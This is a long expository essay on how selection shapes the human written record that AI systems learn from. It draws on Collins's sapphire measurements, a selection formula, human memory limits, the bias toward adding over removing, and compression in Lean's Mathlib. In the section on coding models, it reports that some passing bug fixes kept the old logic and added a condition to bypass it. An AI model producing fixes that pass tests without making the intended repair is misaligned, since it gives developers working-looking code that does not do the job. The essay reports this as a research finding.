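# Selection Biases in Human-Generated Training Data

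## The human record as a selected sample

Selection bias in human-generated training data is the gap between the solutions people have written down, which AI systems learn from, and the solutions that would work. A problem's *solution space* is all of its working solutions, and for many problems it includes some that nobody has found. The *record* is everything people have written down that still exists, and a *corpus* is the part of the record that developers collect to train a model. Statisticians have studied samples of this kind since at least the 1930s, and much of their work applies here. The difficulty is that nobody has a list of the population being sampled, which is all the ways to solve a problem.

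Very little of a working method can reach paper, as the measurement of sapphire crystals shows. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky reported that sapphire has a very high quality factor (Q), up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Q measures how slowly a material's vibrations die away. Physicists wanted such a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, so laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷.

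In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2000) traced part of the delay to details that had never properly reached print. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread, sets it ringing in a vacuum and times the decay. Friction between thread and crystal drains energy and spoils the reading. The Moscow group's book mentions that a "fatty film" at the points of contact is important, and suggests pork fat. In Glasgow, a visiting Moscow physicist used one of two methods. He either laid down a thin ring of lard with a thicker thread and rehung the crystal on fine silk in that ring, or ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that some people's skin produced reliable grease while other people's was too dry. Their notebook has entries for "Fred-greased" thread. In June 1999,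 after visits in both directions, they measured a Q above 10⁸.

Collins attributes only part of the delay to grease. Western physicists also had some doubts about the Russian results and could not rule out that the Russian crystals were special.

### Five stages

The greased thread had to pass five selection stages before a model could learn about it, and it nearly failed at the third.

The Moscow group first had to find this silk by trial and error, and other silks gave them lower values. A method that nobody tries cannot be passed on, however well it would have worked.

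The technique lasted because one laboratory kept doing the experiment and newcomers could watch. If the group had disbanded, the knack would probably have been lost, whatever the book contained.

Most of the method was lost when it was written down. Collins sorts the knowledge that goes unwritten into five kinds. First, an experimenter may hide a trick, or a journal may lack the space for it. Second, two laboratories may attend to different variables, so that one doesn't mention something the other doesn't think to ask about. Third, people can show some things but not describe them, such as how much grease is enough. Fourth, some habits matter without anyone knowing that they do. Fifth, people exercise some skills, like speaking their native language grammatically, without being able to state how. The length of the thread is an example of mismatched attention. The visitor used a very short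 thread, which is less likely to vibrate at the crystal's frequency and absorb its energy. The Moscow book has a diagram with a short thread in it, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was only schematic.

The page also had to survive. A university press published Braginsky's book in English in 1985, and the laboratory notebooks stayed in Moscow, where the visitor could later look up the history of a particular crystal. Finally, a developer has to collect the text, which depends on whether somebody has scanned it, what language it is in, who owns it and what the developer's filters remove.

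The trick with the nose is now in the record because a sociologist was asking questions and put his paper in a university repository. Every example of an unrecorded solution was eventually recorded by someone. Such examples can show that the gap in the record exists, but they are nearly useless for estimating its size.

### The selection formula

Let x stand for a solution, and let p(x) be its share in a *reference distribution*, a stated population of solutions against which someone wants to judge a corpus. Let s(x) be the probability that x passes all five stages. This is the product of five numbers, each of them the chance of passing one stage for a solution that has passed the stages before it. The share of x in a large corpus is then

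q(x) = p(x)s(x) / Σ p(y)s(y)

where the sum runs over every solution y in the reference distribution. The idea is old. *On new tests for the Poisson distribution based on empirical weight functions* (2024) credits it to Ronald Fisher, who in 1934 treated counts of which some values escape observation, three decades before the paper by Rao that people often cite for it. *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* (2021) gives the same expression as the usual way to set up a selection problem, with the name "biasing function" for s.

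Only the ratios between values of s affect the proportions of the corpus. If every solution became ten times less likely to be recorded, the corpus would shrink but its proportions would not change. So s can represent an expected number of copies instead of a probability, which suits a record where one popular method appears in thousands of tutorials.

Suppose that two methods solve a problem equally well and each makes up half of the reference distribution, but one is half as likely as the other to pass each stage. Its share falls to a third after the first stage, a fifth after the second, and about 3% after the fifth, which is its share of the final corpus. If it were only 10% less likely to pass each stage, it would still end with about 37%.

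These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that all five stages are biased in the same direction. Biases at different stages may instead offset each other. If a method is hard to find but easy to explain, few people may discover it, but a larger share of those who do may write it down.

### The reference distribution

A corpus shows only q. A 97-to-3 split between two methods could arise because both were equally common and five selection stages each favored the first. It could equally arise because 97 of every 100 solutions used the first method and the stages treated both alike. Calling the corpus biased therefore has no meaning until someone specifies p.

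Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in this relative sense, to mean deviation from a standard. They imagine a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The data may have no statistical bias as a sample of driving in Pittsburgh, but they are badly skewed towards local customs as a sample of driving across the United States, where the maker plans to sell the car.

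Most open-ended problems have no distribution that weights all possible solutions equally, so such a distribution cannot serve as the standard for judging whether a sample of solutions is biased. Infinitely many computer programs sort a list, for example, since anyone can lengthen a correct program with a step that does nothing. They cannot all have the same probability, because probabilities must sum to one and infinitely many equal weights sum to either zero or infinity. Capping program length makes equal weights possible but gives an absurd standard. Padded programs vastly outnumber concise ones, so a textbook of short, varied sorting programs would count as heavily biased against padding. Giving short programs more weight is an alternative, but the distribution then depends on the programming language used to measure length. Someone also has to decide when two programs differ enough to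 count as two solutions.

So usable reference distributions are narrower, and people have to choose them. One candidate is the set of methods that practitioners use today, published or not. Another is a random sample from a limited set of options, which chemists have used to study reaction conditions. A claim of bias can be tested against either one, though neither is the single correct population of solutions.

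### Rare and absent solutions

*Coverage* is whether a kind of solution appears in the corpus at all, regardless of how often. The standard statistical correction adjusts only frequency.

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) describes this correction for machine learning. The method weights the loss on each training example by the overall chance of selection divided by that example's chance of selection. With the two methods above, a mistake on the rare one would count 32 times as much as a mistake on the common one. On average, the loss is then the same as if the learner had trained on the original even split.

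The proof assumes that every item in the true distribution had some chance of selection. If an item had no chance, the sample contains no examples of it to multiply. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) likewise states that, for medical data, every individual in the target population must have had a non-zero probability of entering the sample.

When solutions are rare rather than absent, reweighting reduces bias but makes the fitted model depend more on chance variation in the sample, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* warns. If half of all solutions appear in only 3% of a thousand texts, about thirty texts have to represent that half. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites work by Liu and Ziebart in which the errors become excessively large when selection is strong. Cortes and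 colleagues estimate the weights from a large unlabelled sample of the true distribution, but nobody has such a sample for most human problem-solving.

It is hard to tell rare methods from absent ones using the corpus alone. A method that appears in one in a million texts will be missing from a random sample of 100,000 about nine times in ten. A model may still find a solution that is missing from the corpus by searching or by combining things the corpus contains, but reweighting the corpus is not the way to get it.

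### Selection for what works

Much of this selection is useful. People drop methods that fail and rarely write up ideas that came to nothing. The formula applies here too if the reference distribution consists of attempts instead of solutions. If one attempt in a hundred works, and a working attempt is three times as likely as a failed one to pass each stage, working attempts make up about 71% of the corpus, up from 1% of all attempts. The same compounding that excluded a good method in the earlier example helps the reader here.

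The sapphire measurements are an example of this. Collins points out that mistakes in this experiment tend to cause energy loss, which lowers the reading, so a falsely low Q is much easier to get than a falsely high one. A literature that keeps the high readings therefore keeps the more trustworthy ones. Keeping the striking results is misleading when chance alone can produce them. *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* gives as an example of a biasing function the expectation that studies with small p-values (results that chance would seldom produce) are more likely to be published.

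Failures also carry information. Collins proposed that experimenters report how many runs and months a first success took, because a newcomer who doesn't know a measurement is hard will give up or decide that the original claim was false. A record can be quite reliable about the methods it contains and still omit how difficult they are and what else would have worked.

### Prejudice, error and other meanings of bias

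Most public discussion of biased AI is about something other than selection bias. In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) separate three uses of the word "bias": unfair treatment of people by machines, the cognitive biases that psychologists find in humans, and *inductive bias*, which is anything besides the data that inclines a learner towards one conclusion. No learner can generalise without inductive bias.

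Social prejudice in text counts as unfair treatment. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) gives a clear example. In present-day America, it is statistically true that a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. It would be wrong to act on the third regularity, for instance by assuming at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Resnik argues that a model trained to match text has no basis for treating this regularity differently from the other two.

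A complete record of what people think would contain that prejudice, along with their factual mistakes. Selection here concerns working solutions that are scarce or missing from the record. A corpus free of both prejudice and falsehood could still describe only one way to hang a crystal. In practice the problems overlap, because when a group of people is seldom published, a corpus will lack many of their methods while containing many opinions about them from other people.

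### Training terms

*Pretraining* means training a model to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. As Resnik explains, the training score is best when the model's probabilities match those of human-written text. In the notation above, pretraining fits the model to q, and p does not appear in the training objective.

*Reinforcement learning* means training a model with rewards for the results of its own attempts. The reward may come from an automatic check or from people who judge the answers. Developers use the version with human judges, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly to curb harmful output.

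A *verifier* is a procedure that checks a proposed solution without comparing it with human examples. A simple example is a chess library that checks whether a position is legal. It accepts any legal position, even one that no player has ever reached. Reinforcement learning with a verifier can therefore reward a solution that is missing from the human record.

### Three human limits

The stages may regularly favour some kinds of solution over others partly because of the people doing the solving. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Thomas Griffiths, a Princeton researcher in psychology and computer science, argues that three limits define the problems human minds have to solve.

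The first limit is time. A person learns everything from well under a million hours of experience, and sometimes has to learn from a handful of examples, because anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would be killed before seeing them all. Human learners therefore rely on strong inductive biases. Computation is limited because each person has one brain of fixed capacity, so people break problems into subgoals and reuse partial solutions. For example, a person solving a Rubik's cube finishes one side first, whereas a computer can look up a shortest path. Communication is limited because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, and Griffiths explains teaching, language, writing and scientific institutions as ways around this limit. The limits also make each other worse, since less time reduces how much one brain can compute, and poor communication makes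 it harder to use what other brains have computed.

Machines need not share these limits. The Go program AlphaGo trained on many human lifetimes of simulated play. The older language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Engineers can also add processors and copy what one system has learned directly into another. Griffiths describes human problems as a subset of the problems that machines might face, and he acknowledges that some machines could face problems in that subset, such as a space probe with little power and a slow radio link.

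This theory is about human intelligence, not the contents of a training corpus. Applying it to a corpus requires the inference that people find and write down mostly the solutions that suit their limits, so the record over-represents those solutions relative to the ones a machine could use. That is plausible, but it needs two further premises. The first is that the solutions that suit people differ from the ones that suit machines, which will be true of only some problems. The second is that people write mainly about methods they can carry out themselves, which is less obvious because they also publish what their computers find. Griffiths himself treats writing and institutions as means of solving problems too big for one brain. If the record has a slant of this kind, it should lean towards what people can manage with help from tools and each other, a much looser constraint than what fits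 in one head.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) do address training data, arguing that AI progress stalls where the data are thin, and that they are thin for mental functions that shape behaviour without being visible in it. Text preserves the behaviour, but a flash of insight happens once and leaves few traces online, and people mostly monitor their own thinking in private. Mineault and colleagues are concerned with the thinking that produced a solution, rather than the details Collins found missing from it.

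To illustrate their thesis, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models, ten times each, to write a web application with three chess puzzles solvable in one move. The models wrote competent interface code, and their most common failure was supplying invalid positions. In a separate session, an AI coding agent kept repeating a failing approach despite feedback, although it had already imported a library that could have checked the positions. These failures fit the thesis, but a model might fail in this way for reasons unrelated to missing data. Mineault and colleagues expect that developers may fix this fault, and they leave open whether training on records of human thought processes would supply the missing abilities. They propose collecting about 500 hours of such data as a first test.

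## Limited memory and computation

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, such as a phone number between hearing and dialling it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. In 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four, after reviewing experiments that kept people from silently repeating or grouping the items.

What counts as one item in memory depends on what the person already knows. Psychologists call a familiar pattern that someone holds as a single unit a *chunk*. The letters F, B and I take up one place in memory for a reader who knows of the agency and three for a reader who doesn't. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master did far better than weaker players on positions from real games, but lost almost all of that advantage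 when the pieces were placed at random. Learning makes chunks bigger without adding many places to hold them, so experts do best with arrangements that resemble ones they have seen before.

Limited memory can bias the written record at two stages. If every part of a solution depends on every other part and none is familiar, few people will find it by thinking, and those who do will struggle to explain it in writing.

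### One piece at a time

In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how memory limits affect reasoning in Minesweeper, a game in which numbers on a grid show how many neighbouring squares hide mines. In the first experiment, 103 people worked through 12 small boards, answering for one marked square at a time. The squares came in an order that kept memory demands low on half the boards, and in a less helpful order on the other half. One group could see the squares they had already dealt with, and the other could not.

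People started out less accurate in the unhelpful order. Both groups began about equally well, but those who couldn't see their earlier squares fell behind as the game went on.

In the second experiment, 55 people chose their own order while looking at the board through a movable window of 3×3 squares. They got 92% right on average. Cheyette and colleagues then fitted a computer model to the participants' moves. The model keeps a list of the mine arrangements still possible for a few squares and uses each new clue to rule some out. If the list outgrows a fixed capacity, the model loses entries at random, which can lead to a false conclusion. It can also drop the list and start on another part of the board.

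The model fit people's moves best with a memory capacity of 13.8 bits. Five unknown squares have 32 possible arrangements of mines. Storing which three of the 32 remain possible takes about 12.3 bits, because there are 4,960 ways to pick three from 32. Storing which four remain takes about 15.1 bits, which exceeds the capacity. The model predicted people's moves much worse when Cheyette and colleagues gave it unlimited memory or removed its ability to anticipate its own forgetting. The figure of 13.8 bits is specific to this game and this way of counting, so it is not a general measure of human memory.

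Each of these boards had only one solution, so memory limits affected how quickly and accurately people reached it, but not which solution they chose. When a problem has several solutions, memory limits can also affect which one people choose. Griffiths attributes subgoals to limited computation and says that a machine with enough computation can plan to the end without them. He says this is why Go experts find some computer moves alien.

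### The Rubik's cube

Twenty moves are enough to solve a Rubik's cube from any position, but the fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred fixed sequences of moves and work from one subgoal to the next. At each point, a solver only has to recognise the current pattern and carry out the sequence that goes with it. Griffiths points out that a short booklet can hold such a method, while he describes the shortest solutions as a gigantic lookup table without much underlying structure.

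The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so a complete table would fill 43 million terabytes even at one byte per position. Programs instead combine much smaller tables with a search.

A short description isn't enough to make a method usable by people, though. A program that tries every sequence of moves in order of length would fit on a page, and it would eventually find a shortest solution, but no person could carry it out. A human method has to be both short to state and light to run. (Mathematicians also prize short descriptions, for partly similar reasons.)

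Whether the 50-move methods are worse depends on the standard. They use more moves than necessary but require less thinking time, and in speed contests the lowest total time wins. A corpus full of them would be quite a fair sample of what works for people solving by hand in timed contests, although it would be badly skewed as a sample of short solutions.

### Chess endgame tables

An *endgame tablebase* gives the result of perfect play for every chess position with few pieces. A program builds it by starting from all the checkmates and working backwards. Complete tables now cover positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. The longest forced mate in them takes 549 moves, and people have no written guide to playing it.

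Strong players have also misplayed much simpler endings. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with king and queen against king and rook, a textbook win. The defender's moves came from the computer scientist Ken Thompson's table. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win in the 50 he was allowed. After a few weeks of study he tried again from another position and won on the fiftieth move.

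Textbooks told the defender to keep the rook close to its king, but the table often gave a distant square as best. Human defenders had rarely played that way, so the books gave attackers little help against it. Browne's second attempt shows that a person can learn from such a table, though he still needed far more moves than the table showed were necessary.

### Overlooking what to remove

People also miss solutions that would fit easily in memory. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on problems where people could either add or remove something.

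One experiment used a Lego structure in which a single pillar at one corner held a roof over a figurine. Participants had to change it so that a masonry brick could sit on top without crushing the figurine, and each block they added cost 10 cents. Most people add pillars, but Meyvis and Yoon point out in *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* that it is simpler and cheaper to remove the existing pillar and let the roof rest on the base. *Most people will add something*, from Science News Explores, reports that 40 of the 98 participants who heard only about the cost of adding removed the pillar, compared with 60 of the 99 who also heard that removing pieces was free.

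The reminder that removal was free told participants little they didn't know, since nobody had said that removing blocks cost anything. Its effect suggests that many people in the first group had not thought of removing blocks. They may instead have assumed that the existing blocks had to stay, but a second task makes this less likely to explain the whole pattern. In this task, which Millisecond's *Adams Task* describes, people turn squares on a 10-by-10 grid green or white to make the pattern symmetrical in as few changes as possible. One quadrant has a few extra green squares, so clearing them takes the fewest changes. Participants could plainly change a square in either direction, but in one version of the task, three practice runs still led more people to subtract, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*.

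Adams and colleagues also found that people under higher mental load more often missed the better solution of removing something. This fits the idea that people try additions first, stop when one works, and consider removal only if they have attention to spare.

*Influence of Solution Efficiency and Valence of Instruction on Additive and Subtractive Solution Strategy in Humans and GPT-4* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) found a weaker human bias toward adding. People changed a smaller grid by describing the changes in words, and in a second task they edited a summary of a news article. On the grid, 66% of people added squares when adding and removing took equally few changes, but only 29% did when removing took fewer. For the summaries, the share who added fell from 57% to 39%. However, the instructions mentioned switching squares in both directions, which may have reminded people that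 they could remove squares.

People can find subtractive solutions if something prompts them or they get several tries. If this carries over to the record, removals should be rarer where people stopped at the first solution that worked than where others kept revising it.

### The same bias in language models

English text also favors addition. The World Economic Forum's *English language pushes everyone* (2023) reports a study in which words for adding were more frequent and more positive than words for removing in contexts of improvement. GPT-3's response to the researchers was that adding something usually makes things better, with sugar in coffee as the example. A model could learn a bias towards addition from such text, or from the people who rate its answers during training.

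Uhler and colleagues gave their tasks to 588 people and ran them 680 times on GPT-4. Of the answers, 57% of the people's and 71% of GPT-4's were additive. GPT-4 added more often when removal became the quicker option, with its additive answers rising from 54% to 69% on the grid task and from 78% to 91% on the summary task.

The grid result is weak evidence of a preference because only 8 of GPT-4's 340 answers were correct, so the percentages mostly reflect the direction of its mistakes. GPT-4 also missed the required word count in most of the summaries. The wording effect is somewhat more convincing. When the instruction said "improve" instead of "edit", GPT-4 lengthened 96% of summaries, up from 76%, while the change in people was too small to distinguish from chance. A later version of the paper added GPT-4o, which shifted towards removal in the summary task when removal was more efficient,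 but not in the grid task.

*More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) used problems that models could solve more often. They asked models to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always answered "abba" and never "bb", and GPT-3.5 Turbo did nearly the same. But "abba" is a common example of a palindrome, so the models may have been reproducing a familiar string. They also asked how to make a tower of five Lego bricks and a tower of four the same height with the fewest pieces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick every time, while Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98% of its valid answers. All these models learned from a great deal of human text, so a bias that reverses between them on such a simple question can't come from that text alone.

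All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. The best evidence on newer models comes from programming. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines how models fix bugs in real software. The study began with five models' answers to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to check each fix. On tasks that all five models solved, the models kept between 28% and 35% of the code that the human developer had removed. In 29% of all passing fixes, the model kept the old logic and added a condition to bypass it.

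Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 tasks in which deletion was a large part of the human developer's repair and added a check that fails if a chosen piece of the old code remains. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, passed the original tests in 63% of attempts and the stricter version in 42%. The added check still holds the models to the developer's choice, and some of the repairs that kept the code may have been valid.

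Their third test avoids that problem by using 200 edits that require only a deletion. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the twelve models, at 79%, and the weakest scored 18%. Most models failed mainly by leaving behind code they should have deleted, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 more often deleted all of it and damaged something else.

Explicitly telling the models to delete the code and not work around it changed success by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction, while the Lego reminder raised removal among people by about 20 points. The comparison is loose because the coding requests had already asked for a deletion. Telling the models exactly which lines to remove raised success by 6.5 to 31.5 points, so much of the failure seems to come from misjudging where a deletion should end rather than from not thinking to delete.

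Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a small model twice, once with 12,821 extra deletion examples that made up 0.7% of the training text. With the extra examples, the model left code behind on 67% of deletion tasks instead of 80%, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 25.4% to 30.7%. These results are consistent with deletions having been too rare in the original training data, but a single small model isn't enough to confirm it.

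### Paper, teams and computers

People seldom have to solve hard problems in their heads, because they have paper, notation, colleagues and computers. The Minesweeper players who could see their earlier squares stayed accurate. Cube solvers in fewest-moves contests, who get an hour with paper, often finish with move counts in the low twenties instead of around 50.

Paper and teamwork ease the limits on human memory and computation more for some problems than for others. Paper can store any number of intermediate results, but a person can still take in only a few at a time when working out how they fit together. A team can share a problem only if it splits into parts that members can work on separately. Both aids favour solutions that can be broken into parts, so they extend what people can find without removing the preference for subgoals.

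Computers can escape that preference, but much of what they find never becomes text. The seven-piece chess tables fill many terabytes of binary files, which a developer collecting prose and code would have little reason to include. Written accounts contain the programs that build the tables, the record of 549 moves, and a selection of positions with human commentary. In the 1990s the English grandmaster John Nunn wrote several books of such commentary, taking positions from Thompson's tables and looking for ideas that players could use. The books cover the part of the tables that a person could explain. Similarly, many articles mention that 20 moves are enough to solve the cube, but few list the actual sequences. Programs work those out on request, so a model that can run such a program doesn't need the sequences in its corpus.

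A solution found by a machine can be recorded in full if it is short. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, which learned by playing a game of assembling computer instructions, found routines for sorting a few items, and some of these routines were shorter than the best human versions. Engineers added them to a widely used open-source C++ library, where anyone collecting public code will pick them up.

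## Why human mathematics is a small part of formal mathematics

A formal system has axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones. *Formal mathematics* is everything that follows from the axioms by these rules, whether or not anyone has worked it out. *Human mathematics* is the part that people have found, or would appreciate if a machine found it. Few other fields can define their solution space this exactly.

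Formal mathematics contains an enormous number of true statements. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. Joining every pair of k true statements with "and" gives roughly k² new true statements, and further rounds give k⁴ and then k⁸. After five rounds, ten statements become about 10³² true but uninteresting ones.

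Human mathematics is therefore bound to be a vanishingly small share of formal mathematics, but this doesn't mean that people have missed anything valuable. A reference distribution that weights every valid deduction equally is as poor as one that weights every padded sorting program equally. Finding a property that the human part has and most of the rest lacks would be more informative.

*Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that people find and value the mathematics that gets much shorter when they name things and then build further names from those names.

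### Place notation

Suppose the only symbol is a stroke for one, so that writing 999 takes 999 strokes. With names for ten and a hundred it takes 27 symbols: nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones. (Digits shorten it again, to three, but the model counts every copy of a unit.)

Let the reach f(s) be the largest number r such that every number up to r can be written with at most s symbols. With a name for each power of ten, the reach is 18 for nine symbols, 198 for 18 symbols, and 1,998 for 27 symbols. Every nine extra symbols multiply the reach by about ten, so f(s) grows like 10^(s/9). Writing the numbers up to r requires only about log₁₀ r names, which is six for a million.

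Aksenov and colleagues extend this to strings of letters. In their commutative model, the order of letters doesn't matter, so aab and aba are the same string. With n letters, and names for b, b², b³ and so on copies of each letter, the reach still grows exponentially, like b^(s/(n(b−1))), and the number of names still grows only logarithmically.

In the free model, order matters, and names help much less. Two letters form 2¹⁰⁰ different strings of length 100, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, compared with only 101 in the commutative model, where only the number of each letter matters. Someone who names any 1,000 strings can write only about 1.02 × 10³⁰ expressions of up to ten symbols, so some string of 100 letters needs at least 11 symbols. By the same reasoning, some string of 200 letters needs at least 21.

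Letting the number of names grow polynomially with length still gives only linear reach. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if there are at most cℓᵖ names for strings of each length ℓ, with c and p constant, then f(s) < ds for some constant d. The set they found that does better in the free model contains exponentially many names at each length.

A set of names can also be too large to be useful. If every square number had a name, four symbols would be enough to write any whole number, because every whole number is a sum of at most four squares. But this would require 1,000 names for the squares up to a million, compared with six for the powers of ten. Since people have limited room for new concepts, Aksenov and colleagues expect human mathematics to rely on sparse sets of names, like those for the powers of ten.

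The commutative model represents human mathematics, and a combination of free models represents formal mathematics. In these models, human mathematics grows only polynomially with length while formal mathematics grows exponentially, so the human share shrinks toward zero as length increases.

### Proofs that names cannot shorten

Some theorems probably have no short proof, no matter what names people invent. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". If no combination of values makes the formula true, that fact is a theorem. With 100 variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to rule out. Computer scientists believe that for many such formulas even the shortest proof is exponentially long, because it more or less has to go through the combinations.

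Aksenov and colleagues argue that radically compressing these proofs would contradict P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. The argument needs a stronger conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, because even if P ≠ NP, short proofs might exist that can't be found quickly. Both conjectures are also about the hardest formulas, while the argument is about typical ones.

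There are still good reasons to expect large incompressible regions in formal mathematics, but some of what lies outside human mathematics is compressible. The endless "and" statements compress very well once the earlier ones have names, and nobody wants them. Compressibility therefore isn't sufficient for people to value a piece of mathematics, though it may be necessary.

### The Mathlib measurements

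Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions and proofs, and a small trusted program checks every step. A large community of volunteers builds Lean's main library, Mathlib. Lean proofs have to identify every earlier result they use, so researchers can trace any theorem down to Lean's most basic terms.

Aksenov and colleagues did this for the version of October 2025, which has 463,719 elements (definitions, lemmas, theorems and so on). They measured three things for each element:

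- Its written length is the number of tokens, or separate words and symbols, in its source code.
- Its depth is the longest chain of references from it down to basic terms.
- Its expanded length is the number of basic terms left after replacing every reference with its full contents, over and over.

The median expanded length roughly doubles with each level of depth, up to a depth of about 300. The median written length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens. Elements with longer source code also expand to more terms, about a third more for each extra token. The longest expansion belongs to a theorem in algebraic geometry and has about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. Barkeshli and colleagues say the written proof is about 600 lines long.

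An expansion counts a fact every time it appears, so 10¹⁰⁴ measures how heavily the proof reuses earlier work, not how many separate ideas the theorem contains.

### What else could explain them

Mathlib contains only mathematics that people chose to write, so these measurements can't show that the rest of formal mathematics is less compressible. That half of the thesis depends on the models and on the argument about Boolean formulas.

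Reuse would produce much the same pattern in a worthless library. Such a library could start with any true statement S, name "S and S", then name the conjunction of two copies of that new statement, and so on. After 300 levels, the last statement would expand to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, copies of S. As in Mathlib, the written length of the statements would stay constant while their expanded length doubled, or gained one bit, with each level.

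The free model can produce the pattern too. Joining the strings ab and ba in both orders gives abba and baab, joining those in both orders gives abbabaab and baababba, and so on. Order matters throughout, each length has only two names, every name is a pair of earlier names, and the length doubles each time.

People choose names that build on each other. Aksenov and colleagues rule out a free model with few names because one name would hardly ever occur inside another, but that is true of names scattered at random, not of names chosen this way. The proof that reach is only linear is about all strings up to a given length, whereas the Mathlib data cover only strings that somebody named. The data therefore fit either model if the names were deliberately nested.

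The way Aksenov and colleagues built their graph makes it hard to detect any effect of order. They counted how often each element refers to every other element but did not record the sequence, so two proofs that use the same lemmas equally often in different ways look identical, as they would in the commutative model. The missing order may matter less than it seems, because expanded length depends only on the counts in both models. They also say that polynomial growth matters rather than commutativity, and that some models in which order partly matters have the same exponential reach. But they infer polynomial growth from how well the model fits and haven't measured it directly.

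The model fits Mathlib only partly. The model's named units are powers of ten, each written as ten copies of the one before, so they all have the same written length. In Mathlib, written length varies, and expanded length rises with it. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib mixes named units with ordinary combinations of them, much as 999 is a combination of powers of ten.

They also don't know which elements correspond to the powers of ten. For the measurements, they treated everything above the basic terms as a name, though they don't think this is the true set of names. When they kept only definition-like elements as names, they got little compression. This result fits poorly with a thesis about nested definitions and suggests that much of the compression comes from reused lemmas and theorems.

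### Mathlib as a sample

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth of only 84 for the February 2026 version. Its graph has 308,129 elements, compared with 463,719 for the older version, so the two groups evidently included different things. Removing an element from the set of names can shorten a chain without changing the expanded length. If the longest expansion were still about 10¹⁰⁴ terms, 84 levels would mean an average of about four bits per level instead of one. Expansion would still be exponential, but the rate depends on what researchers count as a level.

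Li and colleagues also report that Lean automatically adds 74.2% of the references in the network. A mathematician who writes a + 0 = a cites nothing, but Lean adds references to the definitions of addition and of number notation. The rule that everything equals itself is the second most cited element in the library, with 69,580 citations, while the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result in number theory, isn't in the top hundred.

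Li and colleagues leave open whether these patterns come from mathematics itself or from the way people currently produce it. They suggest repeating the analysis on libraries for other proof assistants, such as Isabelle and Mizar. That would help separate the effects of Lean from those of mathematics, but it wouldn't remove human selection, because people also chose what went into those libraries.

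The same problem limits a comparison with *FormaTheoria* (2026), a Lean project working towards the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof. Its dependency graph is exceptionally deep, so deep nesting isn't unique to Mathlib. However, the project takes its theorems from published mathematics and builds on Mathlib. Its own material has about 6.1 references per element, or 19.3 when the parts of Mathlib it uses are included.

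Mathlib is also an uneven sample of human mathematics. In *TheoremGraph*, Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 11.7 million theorem-like statements from mathematics preprints and 388,105 named items from Mathlib and other Lean projects. They describe Lean's coverage as strongest in foundations and standard university material, and much sparser for the research literature.

A search for the most similar statement in the papers returned nothing for about 45% of the Lean items, and deeper searches on a sample of these found almost no close matches. Many of these items are probably steps that an author would consider too obvious to state. If so, Mathlib underrepresents research but also includes much that is never published.

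A fairer test would take valid deductions that nobody had selected for interest, have a program pick the names that shorten them most, and then compare the result with Mathlib. Barkeshli and colleagues describe one possible source of deductions, Minimo, a system that proposes and proves its own conjectures after training only on its own output. Its designers still decided what counts as a good conjecture, so even its deductions would not be a random sample of formal mathematics.

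### Limits that machines share

If a proof has D steps and a prover has b choices at each one, trying every route takes about bᴰ attempts. People still find long proofs, and Barkeshli and colleagues ask whether this is a selection effect, in which people find the proofs that are easy to find. They attribute it partly to selection and partly to people's clever methods. Researchers can't separate these two causes by studying published proofs, because mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts.

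They estimate that even with clever methods, which reduce the number of choices, the time to find a proof grows exponentially, roughly as b^(αm), where m is the complexity of the shortest proof, b is now the effective number of choices per step, and α is a constant near one. If b is two and α is one, a prover that is a million times faster can manage only about 20 more steps in the same time. Names reduce this time by making the proof itself shorter.

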